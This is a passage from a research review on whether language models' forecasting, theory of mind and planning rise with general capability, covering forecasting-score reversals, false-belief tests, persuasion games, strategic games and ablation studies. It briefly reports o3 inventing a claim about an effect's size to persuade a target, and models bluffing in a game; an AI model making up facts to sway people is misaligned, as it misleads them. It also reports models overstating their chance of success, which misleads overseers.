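The Brier score and CRPS can rank the same two forecasts in opposite orders. In an invented example, an epidemic ends with 1,000 cases a day. The weaker model forecast a 50% chance of 200 cases and a 50% chance of 1,000, while the stronger model forecast an 80% chance of 1,000 and a 20% chance of 50,000.

Suppose the question is whether there will be more than 500 cases, and there turn out to be. The weaker model gives a probability of 0.5, so its Brier score is 0.25. The stronger model gives a probability of 1, so its score is a perfect 0.

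CRPS also includes the squared error at every other threshold. The weaker model's forecast is wrong by 0.5 at every threshold between 200 and 1,000, which adds 0.5² × 800, or 200. The stronger model's forecast is wrong by only 0.2, but at every threshold between 1,000 and 50,000, which adds 0.2² × 49,000, or 1,960, almost ten times as much. CRPS grows with the size of the miss, whereas a Brier score for one threshold cannot exceed 1.

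The stronger model's high forecasts score worse on average CRPS only if they give extreme outcomes too much probability or make those outcomes too extreme. If one epidemic in five really did reach 50,000 cases, the stronger model would have the better average CRPS.

Merrill and colleagues found that the high forecasts caused the problem in FreeCiv too. For the four quantities that often fell during a game, the correlation between the ECI and the accuracy of the 90th percentile dropped from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest. Accuracy at the 10th percentile changed little. They also converted the models' percentiles into answers to yes-or-no questions. Accuracy on these questions correlated at +0.50 with the ECI, compared with −0.51 for CRPS on the same forecasts, so the question format cannot explain the change of sign.

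At the longest horizon, actual amounts were at or below the models' 90th percentile forecasts only 61% of the time on average, when they should have been 90% of the time. More capable models came closer to 90% because they gave higher 90th percentiles and wider ranges overall, so they were not simply overconfident. They did better on this common measure of calibration, but when they forecast too high, their misses were large enough to outweigh the advantage.

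### How general is the reversal?

On three of the real-world datasets, covering COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, more capable models forecast worse, with correlations from −0.54 to −0.67. Merrill and colleagues chose these datasets knowing that the growth had ended, so the results cannot show how often this failure occurs. The measles evidence is better because the researchers used all 1,339 suitable seasons in US states from 1928 to 1962. More capable models forecast measles cases better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse twenty weeks ahead (−0.41). For influenza, which rose less steeply, the correlation did not reverse.

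Families of similar models can make a sample look larger than it is, so Merrill and colleagues repeated the FreeCiv analysis with only the most capable model from each of 16 families. The reversal remained, and the correlation strengthened from −0.42 to −0.68. They also compared two sizes of Llama 3.1 before and after post-training, and found that greater size and post-training each made long-range forecasts of the simulated epidemics worse. This comparison is stronger evidence than a correlation across developers because fewer things differ between the models.

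Telling models what the numbers represented had mixed results. Naming the country and start date changed the correlation for COVID-19 from −0.49 to +0.39. More capable models might reason better about epidemics, but they might also have memorised how the pandemic went. For hyperinflation, naming the data made no difference, even though models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. In one forecast, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices but still followed the trend, giving medians about seven million times too high.

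These results make it hard to treat forecasting as one capability when testing whether it rises and falls with others. If theory of mind correlated at 0.7 with the ECI, general capability alone would give it a correlation of about +0.32 with accuracy on FreeCiv's yes-or-no questions and about −0.29 with CRPS accuracy at the longest horizon. Two research teams studying the same models could therefore reach opposite conclusions, depending on which measure they used. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to add questions about percentiles to ForecastBench in autumn 2026, which could show whether the reversal also appears on its real-world questions.

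### Theory of mind rises with model size

The link between theory of mind and general capability has less direct evidence. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models whose parameters anyone can download on 192 passages, made from 12 stories in 16 versions each. Each story resembles the one about Sally's sandwich, but in half the versions the character sees the other person move the object. Each passage stops just before naming a location, as in "John believes the book is in the...".

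The researchers measured whether the model gave a higher probability to the original location or the new one as the next word. The original location is right only if the character missed the move, so a model that always prefers the original location, or always the new one, scores 50%.

The 41 models averaged 56.4%, the best model scored 74.5%, and people scored 82.7%. After correction for the number of tests, only 14 models responded reliably to what the character knew. Differences in score among the other 27 may be largely noise, which would hide part of any correlation with general capability.

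Larger models tended to do better, with accuracy rising about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. After accounting for size, neither the amount of training text nor whether a model had learned to follow instructions had a significant effect. Together the three factors explained 44% of the variance in accuracy. But the best score came from versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, and a version with 32 billion did worse.

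Trott and colleagues did not compare these scores with a general benchmark. Larger models also do better on most other tests, so general ability could explain the trend, but so could a theory-of-mind mechanism that improves with size. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could give the same 41 models tests on unrelated subjects and see whether theory-of-mind scores still varied with size after controlling for the results.

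The results are also for small models that answer without reasoning first. Zhou and colleagues' ability profiles suggest that reasoning helps with mind modelling, so the gap between the best of these models and people is weak evidence of how today's leading systems compare with people.

Wording also affected the answers. Both models and people were more likely to choose the original location after "John thinks the book is in the..." than after "John looks for the book in the...". The word "thinks" seems to suggest that the belief may be false. If a test uses that wording throughout, a model can gain points on false-belief stories without following what John saw. It should lose points on stories in which he saw the move, but a test with only false-belief stories would not show that loss.

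### Planning: a steep rise among language models

Three OpenAI models have both planning results from Corrêa and colleagues and ECI scores in the list that Merrill and colleagues used. GPT-3.5, with an ECI of 114, solved none of the 360 planning tasks. GPT-4.1, at 138, solved 20, and GPT-5, at 150, solved 205. The number of tasks solved therefore rose much more over the last 12 ECI points than over the 24 before them. A test that is too hard for weaker models will produce this pattern.

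Three models from one developer are weak evidence for a correlation. If planning were unrelated to the ECI, the two would still rank three models in the same order one time in six. Release dates could also explain the order.

The link may also depend on the names in the tasks, since replacing them with random strings reduced the number of tasks GPT-5 solved by much more than it did for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Researchers should therefore compare scores on both the original and renamed tasks with general capability. If a model's general score helps predict how much its performance drops when the names change, that score may partly measure the ability to reason about unfamiliar symbols.

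AI systems other than language models can plan without general capability. The best specialised planning program beat GPT-5 on the same tasks, although such programs cannot read a story or forecast an election. In language models, planning may improve with general capability because developers train one network to do everything, not because planning requires general capability.

The length of task that a model can complete depends on how well it plans, but also on how rarely it makes mistakes. A model that carries out each step correctly 99% of the time, and cannot recover from errors, will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time, even with a perfect plan. If its accuracy per step rises to 99.9%, it will succeed 90% of the time with the same plan. Long software tasks also require knowledge of tools and the ability to notice and repair mistakes. A rise in the length of tasks that models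 complete may therefore reflect better planning, greater reliability or more knowledge.

### Comparing all three in the same models

None of these studies measured forecasting, theory of mind and planning in the same models, so their results cannot give the correlations between the three. They also used different measures of general capability:

| Capability | Number of models | Measure of general capability | Finding |
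|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting in FreeCiv | 27 or 28 | ECI | From −0.42 to +0.67, depending on horizon and scoring rule |
| Ranking ventures | 19 | Humanity's Last Exam | Correlation of 0.57 |
| Theory of mind in false-belief stories | 41 | Number of parameters | About 8 percentage points per tenfold increase |
| Planning tasks | 3 | ECI | Scores rise with ECI |

The sets of models barely overlap. The three OpenAI models took both the planning tests and the forecasting tests by Merrill and colleagues, but none of the 29 models in the main forecasting comparison is among the 41 in the theory-of-mind study.

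Researchers could next give planning and theory-of-mind tests to the 29 models that Merrill and colleagues list. The false-belief passages would need a new format, because commercial developers often do not show researchers the probability of every possible next word. The passages would probably also need to be harder, so that the strongest models do not all score alike. Researchers should report forecasting accuracy separately for yes-or-no questions and for amounts, and for short and long horizons. Twenty-nine models would still give only a rough answer. If two capabilities had a correlation of 0.3 after controlling for the ECI, the 95% interval would run from about −0.08 to 0.61.

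## Tasks that need two of the capabilities at once

Testing the same models on each capability separately would show whether their scores rise together, but not whether a model can use one capability to help with another, such as working out what somebody believes and then planning around it. If theory of mind and planning are integrated, a model that is good at each should also do well on a task that needs both.

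How well a model should do on a joint task depends on how hard each part is for it. Suppose a model infers people's beliefs correctly 80% of the time and, when it has the beliefs right, finds a successful plan 90% of the time. If it uses both skills equally well in the joint task, it should succeed about 72% of the time. A score far below that suggests that the model has trouble combining the skills, or that the joint task makes one of them harder than the separate test did. A high score may not show that the model used both skills, because it may be possible to succeed with only one.

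### A persuasion game with a rational target

In the game MindGames, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged each of three things, which makes nine effects. The persuader knows all nine, but the target knows only five. Moore and colleagues chose the effects so that the target starts out preferring a proposal the persuader doesn't want, and would prefer another unwanted one if it knew all nine. To win, the persuader has to reveal two particular effects and withhold others.

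The example below is adapted from the study, with some effects invented to complete it. The policies concern AI, and the persuader wants proposal A. The target values safety, development speed and public trust equally, so an increase in any of them counts as +1 and a decrease as −1. Effects the target doesn't know about count as zero.

| Proposal | Safety | Development speed | Public trust | Target's total at the start | Total after two disclosures | Total with all the facts |
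|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 (unknown) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | +1 (unknown) | +1 (unknown) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1 (unknown) | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target first prefers C. If the persuader reveals that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, A has the highest total and wins. Either fact alone produces a tie, and in a tie the target stays with C. A persuader who also reveals both facts about B loses, because B's total rises to 2. The persuader has to know both what the target knows and what it values. If this target disliked fast development, learning that A speeds it up would count against A.

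In the first experiment, the target was a program that always chose the proposal with the highest total. It answered questions about its knowledge and values truthfully but gave no information unasked, and rhetoric had no effect on it. In half the games, the persuader could see the target's knowledge and values, and in the other half had to ask about them. OpenAI's o3 and 124 people each played about 200 games of both kinds.

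| Persuader | Games won when the target's mental states were visible | Games won when the persuader had to ask |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 65% | 6% |
| People | 22% | 29% |

A persuader who reveals facts at random would rarely win. Two of the nine facts are necessary, two are harmful and five make no difference, so the chance of winning after n random disclosures is

(7/9)^n × (1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n)

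The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance of then disclosing both necessary ones. Their product peaks at 7.5%, with six disclosures. Moore and colleagues rounded this up to 10% for the first experiment, and o3's 6% was not significantly different from 10%.

When o3 was shown the target's mind, it won 65% of games, so it can usually work out which facts to reveal. If it could use what it learned by asking just as effectively as what it was shown, and won only when it had learned everything it needed, its 6% success rate when it had to ask would mean that it learned enough in about 9% of games (0.06 / 0.65).

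The conversations show the same pattern. When they had to ask, people asked the target 6.1 questions per game about its knowledge or values and disclosed 2.5 facts. o3 asked 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts, which made it more likely to reveal something harmful. In one game, o3 sent three messages praising proposal A for faster development and greater public trust before it asked whether the target liked those things, and the target disliked both. o3 then claimed that A's effect on safety was about three times as large as the others, but the target ignored this argument. The game specifies only the direction of each effect, not its size.

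### Why o3 may have failed

Moore and colleagues explain the results by distinguishing two kinds of theory of mind. An associative theory of mind links observable cues to behaviour, for instance by assuming that people choose whatever best fits their stated preferences. This is enough when the persuader is shown those preferences. A causal theory of mind represents beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour, so the persuader can tell which beliefs and desires it still needs to find out. Moore and colleagues think people have both kinds, and that o3 may have only the associative kind.

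They concede that other weaknesses could produce the same scores. o3 might be poor at planning over several steps, have too little working memory, or lose track of who knows what. It may also have acted as if its partner were more cooperative, since most of the conversation in its training data is between people who volunteer relevant information. Finally, the target relied on GPT-4o to recognise questions and disclosures, and GPT-4o may have made mistakes.

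The first of these alternatives is hard to dismiss. Planning includes recognising that you lack information and collecting it before acting, even when no other mind is involved, as when an engineer tests a faulty machine before choosing a repair. A version of the game in which the persuader queries a machine's hidden settings could help to separate the explanations. If o3 failed that too, it would have trouble gathering information in general. If it succeeded, the case for a weakness in theory of mind would be much stronger.

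People did no better when they could see the target's mental states, so their main difficulty was probably calculating what to reveal. Their results ranged from winning every game to winning none. People who understand beliefs and desires can still lose most of their games, so a low score on a joint task does not show which capability is missing. The contrast between o3's two scores is better evidence than its low score alone.

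An earlier version of the experiment, reported in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), gave a similar result. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of games when it could see the target's mental states but did not significantly exceed the 10% baseline when it had to ask about them. The language models in that study asked about everything relevant in at most 23% of games, compared with about 40% for people. The problem therefore persisted from o1-preview to o3, but both are OpenAI models, and o3 dates from April 2025.

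### Persuading people without modelling them

In the second experiment, people replaced the rational program as targets. Moore and colleagues assigned each target a set of values and paid a bonus for choosing the best proposal according to those values. o3 now won 51% of games even when it could not see the target's mental states, compared with 34% for human persuaders, though that difference could be due to chance. When the mental states were visible, o3 won 66% and human persuaders 35%. Yet o3 averaged only 0.4 questions per game when the mental states were hidden.

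To see what had changed, the researchers worked out which proposal the rational program would have chosen after the same conversations. By that measure, o3 would have won only 2% of the games with hidden mental states. Ties seem to account for part of the gap. In the example above, a target who has learned only that A speeds up development sees A and C as equally good. The program stays with C, whereas a person may go along with the persuader because A is no worse.

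o3 did not win by leading people into bad decisions. The human targets never chose a proposal that was worse for them than the program's choice, and in 19% of games they chose a better one. These figures come from 184 of the 413 games, since Moore and colleagues excluded unfinished games and those in which the target's first choice did not fit the assigned values.

The third experiment used real opinions that people had given in a survey. o3 won 43% of games when it could not see those opinions and 94% when it could, compared with 37% and 54% for human persuaders. The 94% is 17 wins in 18 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 99%. Persuaders in this experiment could also try to change what the target valued. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

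A model can therefore be persuasive without the combination of skills that the first experiment was meant to isolate. In most persuasion studies, the target is a person who can be swayed by rhetoric, familiar arguments or sheer volume of information, so the results are weak evidence of whether a model can plan with theory of mind.

### Creating beliefs by moving people and objects

A different joint task takes conversation out of the problem. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave models a set of beliefs to create in fictional characters by controlling what the characters saw. In one example, Olivia has to believe that a laptop is in the break room while she is in the cafeteria and the laptop is in reception. The solution has three steps:

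1. Send Olivia to the break room and put the laptop there too.
2. Send her on to the cafeteria.
3. Carry the laptop to reception.

Reversing the last two steps would spoil the plan, because Olivia would see the laptop being taken away. Harder tasks combine up to three such goals, or involve beliefs about beliefs, such as making Liam think that Olivia thinks the laptop is in the break room. The researchers tested six models on 600 tasks, set in places such as a hospital and a wedding reception. Forty people attempted the same tasks between them, using a display where they could drag people and objects around.

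Each task also had a version with no planning. The model read a story in which the goals had already been met, then answered questions about where things were and what the characters believed. It passed only if every answer was right. The table shows the results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, calculated from Slater and colleagues' counts.

| Model | Passed by answering questions | Passed by acting |
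|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | Under 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

People passed about 55% of the tasks by acting, more than any model except GPT-5. The rate for people in general is probably lower, since participants first had to complete two simple tasks of the same kind.

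Across all six models, the two columns have a correlation of about 0.8, but this comes from the gap between the two small, older models and the rest. Among the four stronger models, the correlation is about −0.9, and their ranking on planning to change beliefs is the exact reverse of their ranking on answering questions about beliefs. Four models are too few to show that the abilities trade off, and the two larger Claude models differ by only one task in the first column. Still, a good score on belief questions did not guarantee success at planning to change beliefs.

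The paired tasks also allow a comparison within each model. If both versions draw on the same understanding of a situation, a model that gets the questions wrong should be more likely to fail when it has to act. Slater and colleagues measure this with the normalised failure lift, which can be written as

lift = (f(q) − f) / (1 − f)

where f is the share of acting tasks the model fails, and f(q) is the share it fails among tasks whose questions it also got wrong. A lift of 0 means that failing the questions gives no information about failing to act, and a lift of 1 means that every failure on the questions comes with a failure to act.

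Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 52.5% of the acting tasks overall and 69.4% of those whose questions it had answered wrongly, a lift of 0.36. For GPT-5, the figures were 20.5% and 27.5%, a lift of only 0.09. GPT-5 succeeded at acting in 74 tasks whose questions it got wrong. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at problems presented as tasks to carry out. Random mistakes would also weaken the link between answering and acting, and running each task several times would show how much of the mismatch they cause.

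GPT-5's 80% doesn't necessarily contradict o3's 6% in the persuasion game, because the tasks differ in what the model has to find out. Slater and colleagues' characters begin in the same room, go where the model sends them and learn only what they see. The model controls every event that could change a belief, so it never has to ask the characters what they think. The closest comparison is with the persuasion games in which o3 had access to the target's mental state and won 65%. A stricter test would give some characters initial beliefs that the model had to discover.

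The planning part and the belief part both made the tasks harder. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, each additional goal cut the odds of success on false-belief tasks by about 60%. Models and humans were better at getting characters and objects to the right places than at giving characters the right beliefs. They were also better at creating true beliefs than false ones, perhaps because a false belief requires hiding something from the character. The setting affected the models' performance more than humans', which suggests that the models relied partly on associations with particular words or places.

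### Strategic games

In a repeated game, a player has to predict what the opponent will do and choose accordingly. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses an inspection game to test whether telling models to predict also makes them act better. For 150 rounds, the model plays an employee who can work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee does best to work when the employer inspects and to shirk otherwise. The employer is a program that adapts to what the employee seems to expect.

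Without special instructions, some models barely played strategically. GPT-4.1 worked in 5% of rounds and DeepSeek's model in 1%, so the employer could easily anticipate them. The researchers then had the models predict the employer's next choice and used the prediction to select the best reply. GPT-4.1's average payoff per round rose from 0.37 to 0.56, and DeepSeek's from 0.36 to 0.50. People averaged 0.55, and GPT-5, which was not told to predict, averaged 0.53.

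Sohail and colleagues attribute these gains to better reasoning about the opponent, which would mean that theory of mind improved planning. The accuracy of the predictions fits that explanation for only one of the three models that received the instruction, GPT-4.1, which predicted the employer's choices better than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did significantly worse, even though its payoff rose by more than half.

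A simpler explanation is that making predictions led the models to vary their choices, which made them harder to exploit. Across the seven groups of models and the human group, those that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more. The correlation was 0.74, but with only eight groups, the interval runs from 0.06 to 0.95. A control could give each model random predictions. If these raised its payoff as much as its own predictions did, the gain would come from varying its choices and not from modeling the opponent.

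The second game, a form of rock-paper-scissors, varied how deeply the opponent reasoned. The simplest opponent did not model the other player. The next predicted the player's moves, and the most sophisticated assumed the player was predicting its moves too. As the opponent became more sophisticated, people's scores fell slightly and DeepSeek's fell much more. GPT-5's scores rose, and they were higher than people's against all three opponents.

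GPT-5 can evidently use an opponent's past moves to make good choices. But the opponents were programs that followed rules, so a player could exploit them by spotting patterns, without attributing beliefs to anyone. Sohail and colleagues also used each player's moves to estimate how often the player reasoned one level deeper than the opponent, which is the best response. Players who did this more often did not score significantly better in any group. For GPT-5, this may be because copies of one model differ too little for a correlation to appear.

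Games could also show whether different strategic skills vary together across models, if the data are sound. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected and partly retracted their first comparison of seven models on several games. One game tested how well a model could predict a partner's confidence after hearing a clue, and another tested bluffing. In the first release, ratings on these two games had a correlation of −0.95, so models that were good at understanding a partner appeared to be bad at outwitting an opponent.

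Much of this came from a limit on the length of answers. Some models reached the limit while still reasoning and returned no answer, so the software recorded a fixed move instead. This happened in 1,274 of the 1,280 moves by the model Kimi K2 in the bluffing game. The error also raised the ratings of models whose own answers were complete, because they gained points by beating opponents whose moves the software had filled in.

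After Pechon-Elkins and Chun removed the invalid moves, only four models had usable ratings on both games. The correlation between the ratings was −0.36, with an interval from −0.96 to 0.85. No correlation among four models could have been statistically significant on their test. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, and the test treats perfect agreement and perfect disagreement as equally extreme, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/24, or 0.083. Another pair of games had a correlation of 0.89 across five models, which would fit a general factor but is no more conclusive.

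Another problem with the bluffing game is that the wording of the instructions can change which model seems more willing to deceive. GPT-4o-mini bluffed in 8% of the relevant rounds when the instructions described the game as a story about claims and challenges, but in 65 to 67% when they gave the rules in formal or minimal terms. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed in 58 to 59% under all three descriptions.

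### Whether predictions and inferences fit together

Another test of integration is whether one model's answers to different questions agree with one another. Someone who predicts actions from beliefs and desires should be able to use the same understanding to infer beliefs and desires from actions. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o for this consistency in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*.

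In their first set of problems, Jason stands next to a box, about 50 steps from a basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The researchers told GPT-4o what was in each container, what Jason believed was there and which fruits he liked, then asked it to predict which container he would open. Walking to the basket makes sense only if Jason thinks the box holds nothing but fruit he dislikes. The researchers tested all 243 combinations and compared GPT-4o's answers with several sets of rules. The answers best matched the full set, which accounted for beliefs, desires and the effort of walking. But the box was the correct prediction in 85% of cases, which limited how well the problems could distinguish between the sets of rules.

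Another version of the task keeps the same logic but moves it to a film festival. Jason's counterpart can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90, and each may be an action film, a romance or both. The early film corresponds to the box, the late one to the basket, and waiting to walking. A model that reasons from beliefs, desires and the time or effort an action takes should give matching answers in both settings. GPT-4o's predictions for the containers correlated at only 0.48 with its predictions for the films.

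Inferences about the characters' minds were even less uniform. GPT-4o's answers in the two settings correlated at 0.78 when it had to infer beliefs, 0.18 when it had to infer desires, and 0.39 when it had to infer both together. It may have a fairly general way of inferring beliefs, but this does not seem to extend to desires.

Their last study checked whether GPT-4o's inferences followed from its own predictions, even if those predictions were wrong. In an invented example, a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to Jason opening the box if he likes apples and 0.3 if he doesn't. If both are equally likely beforehand and Jason opens the box, the probability that he likes apples should be 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. A model that answers 0.4 cannot be using the same assumptions about Jason to predict his actions and to infer his preferences. Muchovej and colleagues report that GPT-4o's consistency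 was low.

This is evidence against inverse planning as a description of how GPT-4o infers mental states, since an observer who reverses a model of planning should pass this test automatically. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4o has no theory of mind. GPT-4o's answers came from its next-word probabilities, without any reasoning first, and small changes in wording can shift such probabilities. People may not be perfectly consistent either. The version tested dates from May 2024, so newer models that reason before answering might do better.

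If a language model does not reliably connect its predictions and inferences, a separate program can connect them. Gelpí and colleagues built a system in which the language model suggests what someone might want or believe and estimates how likely the observed action would be in each case. The program then applies Bayes' rule to those estimates. On a task based on earlier inverse planning experiments, the combined system came close to the best possible answers and beat language models working alone, including when they reasoned step by step. The method even improved the results of small models that usually do badly on such tests.

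The gain shows that the models' estimates contained useful information that the models had failed to combine on their own. It doesn't show that the models lacked an understanding of planning, because they supplied the estimates of how likely each action was. The added program also does the arithmetic without errors and considers every suggested explanation, which could help on many problems unrelated to minds. To find out how much of the gain is specific to theory of mind, researchers could use the same program on a problem such as diagnosing a fault from its symptoms and compare the gains.

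### Forecasting one's own success

Self-prediction becomes part of a joint task when a decision depends on it. An agent deciding whether to take on a task, for example, must forecast its chance of success and then choose what to do. Suppose success earns 1 point and failure loses 1 point. The agent should accept any task on which its chance of success is above 0.5. If its real chance is 0.4 but it forecasts 0.8, it will accept and lose 0.2 points on average, even though it chose correctly given its forecast.

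Barkan and colleagues found this pattern in language models. They asked models to forecast their success on programming tasks, and also let them decide which tasks to accept when failure carried a penalty. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own forecasts, but the forecasts were too optimistic, so the models accepted too many tasks. Some models became less overconfident and chose better after experiencing failures, but others did not.

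Like o3 in the persuasion game, these models could choose reasonably from the information they had, but that information was poor. On tasks with several steps, several of the models became more overconfident as they progressed, and models trained to reason at length were no better than others at forecasting their own success. Better planning does not seem to come with better self-prediction.

The models that Binder and colleagues trained to predict their own answers show a similar gap between predicting and acting. They got no better at coordinating with copies of themselves. Predicting themselves well should help with this, because a copy will tend to act as the original does. The models may have learned to answer questions about their own behaviour without learning to use the answers.

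The design of the persuasion game could also help to show whether the problem here is forecasting or planning. Researchers could give a model its true success rate on similar tasks in half the trials and let it rely on its own forecast in the other half. If the model chose well only when given the true rate, the problem would be its forecasts. If it chose badly in both halves, it would be failing to plan even with an accurate forecast.

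## Evidence from inside the models

A model that answers belief questions well and also plans well may use the same internal parts for both or different ones, and its answers alone rarely reveal which. Switching off parts of the network, called ablation, can reveal more. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing template for studying the three capabilities. It compares theory of mind with pragmatic language, the understanding of what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, as with irony or a hint.

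### How functional localisation works

Neuroscientists look for the brain areas that support theory of mind by comparing brain activity during stories that require reasoning about mental states with activity during similar stories that don't. Tsvilodub and colleagues applied this method, called functional localisation, to language models. In one of their target stories, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. The model has to say where Tom will look first. In a control story, a transit agency changes a bus route's departure time after printing the schedule, and the model has to say what the printed schedule shows. Both stories contain outdated information, but only Tom's involves a person who believes it.

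The procedure has four steps:

1. *Record.* Give the model about 100 stories of each kind and record the activity of every unit just before the model answers. A unit is one of the numbers in the output of a layer.
2. *Compare.* Calculate how reliably each unit's activity differs between target and control stories.
3. *Select.* Keep the units with a statistically significant difference, up to 1% of all units.
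4. *Ablate.* Set those units to zero and test the model on other tasks.

The comparison uses the t-statistic, which for unpaired stories is

t = (m₁ − m₂) / sqrt(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m is the unit's average activity, s its standard deviation and n the number of stories, with 1 for target stories and 2 for controls. Suppose a unit averages 0.8 on 100 target stories and 0.5 on 100 control stories, with a standard deviation of 0.6 on both. Then t is about 3.5, which would be significant for a single unit. But at the usual 5% threshold, a network with 100,000 units would produce about 5,000 significant differences by chance, so the researchers corrected for the number of units.

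Zeroing any 1% of a network might harm it, so Tsvilodub and colleagues, as a control, zeroed an equal number of units whose activity differed least between the two kinds of story. If the selected units matter especially for theory of mind, zeroing them should do more damage than zeroing the control units.

A localiser is a way of selecting units. Four localisers each used one set of stories, about false beliefs and desires, economic games, deceit and irony, or moral choices. A fifth pooled all the stories. Three stricter ones scored each unit by its weakest contrast between any type of target story and any type of control story, so a unit that responded to false beliefs but not to desires would score low.

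### Theory of mind and pragmatics across 48 models

Before ablating anything, Tsvilodub and colleagues tested 48 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 pragmatics datasets. The models' average scores on the two kinds of test correlated at 0.68. The 95% interval would be about 0.49 to 0.81 if the models were independent, but they come from only seven families, and the sample often includes two versions of the same model.

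The researchers then controlled for each model's size and type (with or without post-training) and found that theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than scores on two basic language tests did. One of these tests covers grammar, and the other covers whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation is therefore unlikely to come only from models' grasp of English.

The comparison doesn't rule out general ability as the explanation, because it did not include tests of knowledge, mathematics or planning, which might have predicted pragmatics just as well. A stricter version would control for a score for general ability, such as the ECI, calculated without any theory-of-mind or pragmatics tests.

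Tsvilodub and colleagues also found no clear difference in average accuracy between the two kinds of test and took this as support for shared mechanisms. That is weak support, because two unrelated tests can be equally hard.

### What the ablations damaged

The ablation experiments covered 20 models from four families. On average, zeroing the theory-of-mind units lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics, but only slightly more than the control ablation did. Theory-of-mind scores fell by an estimated 0.25, of which 0.06 was beyond the control's effect. These estimates appear to be changes in log-odds. If so, a model that normally scores 70% would drop to about 64.5% without its theory-of-mind units and to about 66% after the control ablation. The control ablation therefore did roughly three-quarters as much damage as zeroing the theory-of-mind units. The same holds for pragmatics,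 where the estimates were 0.30 and 0.07.

Results also differ widely between localisers, which the averages don't show. In the table below, a positive number is a drop in score after ablation, and "extra" is the drop beyond that of the control.

| Stories used to select units | Damage to theory of mind | Extra damage to theory of mind | Extra damage to pragmatics | Damage to basic language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
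| Economic games | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| False beliefs and desires | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| False beliefs and desires, strict | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| All stories | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Moral choices | 0.19 | −0.11 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| Deceit and irony | 0.14 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Beliefs, desires, deceit and irony, strict | 0.14 | −0.04 | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| Deceit and irony, strict | 0.08 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.03 |

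Most of the overall result comes from the economic-games localiser. Without it, the average extra damage falls from about 0.07 to about 0.01 for both abilities. For five of the eight localisers, removing the control units hurt theory of mind at least as much as removing the theory-of-mind units did. Removing the units selected with the deceit and irony stories hurt pragmatics no more than removing the control units did, even though those stories should be the most relevant to pragmatics.

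The economic games are also flawed as a localiser. In one story, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch turns her offer into 1 euro and Ben rejects it. The target question asks what Ben believes about Nora, while the control question asks how much money he will have. Both questions use the same story, so most of the text is identical, but the control answer is an amount of money and the target answer is not. The method keeps units that respond more strongly to one question than the other, whichever question that is, so some of the selected units may help the model produce numbers.

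Another doubt is that some ablations seem to disrupt the whole model more than others. Across the eight rows of the table, damage to theory of mind has a correlation of about 0.98 with damage to basic language, as measured by the grammar and sentence tests. The localisers overlap, so these are not eight independent results. Averaged over all localisers, ablation did not clearly lower basic language scores, but the damage to pragmatics was not credibly larger than the damage to basic language either (difference 0.17, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.41).

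In 13 of the models, Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested entity tracking by describing the contents of several boxes and asking what was in one of them. For most localisers, ablation reduced performance on this task more than on theory of mind or pragmatics. Performance on verbal and story analogies fell less, or in a different pattern. This fits the explanation that the tests make overlapping demands, since a reader of a false-belief story also has to remember where things are.

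The localiser based on false beliefs and desires gives the best evidence that theory of mind and pragmatics share parts of a model. The units it identified mattered clearly more than the control units for both abilities. Even these shared parts may do something as basic as keeping track of objects.

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested neither planning nor forecasting, so their results don't directly show how either relates to theory of mind. Researchers could extend the method to both. For planning, they could show a model the same arrangement of blocks twice, asking once for the next move towards a goal and once which blocks are clear. For forecasting, they could show it the same news report twice, asking once how likely an event is by a certain date and once what has already happened according to the report. They would then zero each set of units and measure all three capabilities, along with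 entity tracking and basic language. To avoid the problem with the economic games, the target and control questions should have the same type of answer.

### How models keep track of beliefs

Ablation can show that some units matter, but not what they compute. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out, step by step, how models answer questions about what characters know. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must then say what one of them believes a container holds, and the right answer is "unknown" if that character could not have known. They studied two Llama models, with 70 and 405 billion parameters, and a Qwen model with 14 billion.

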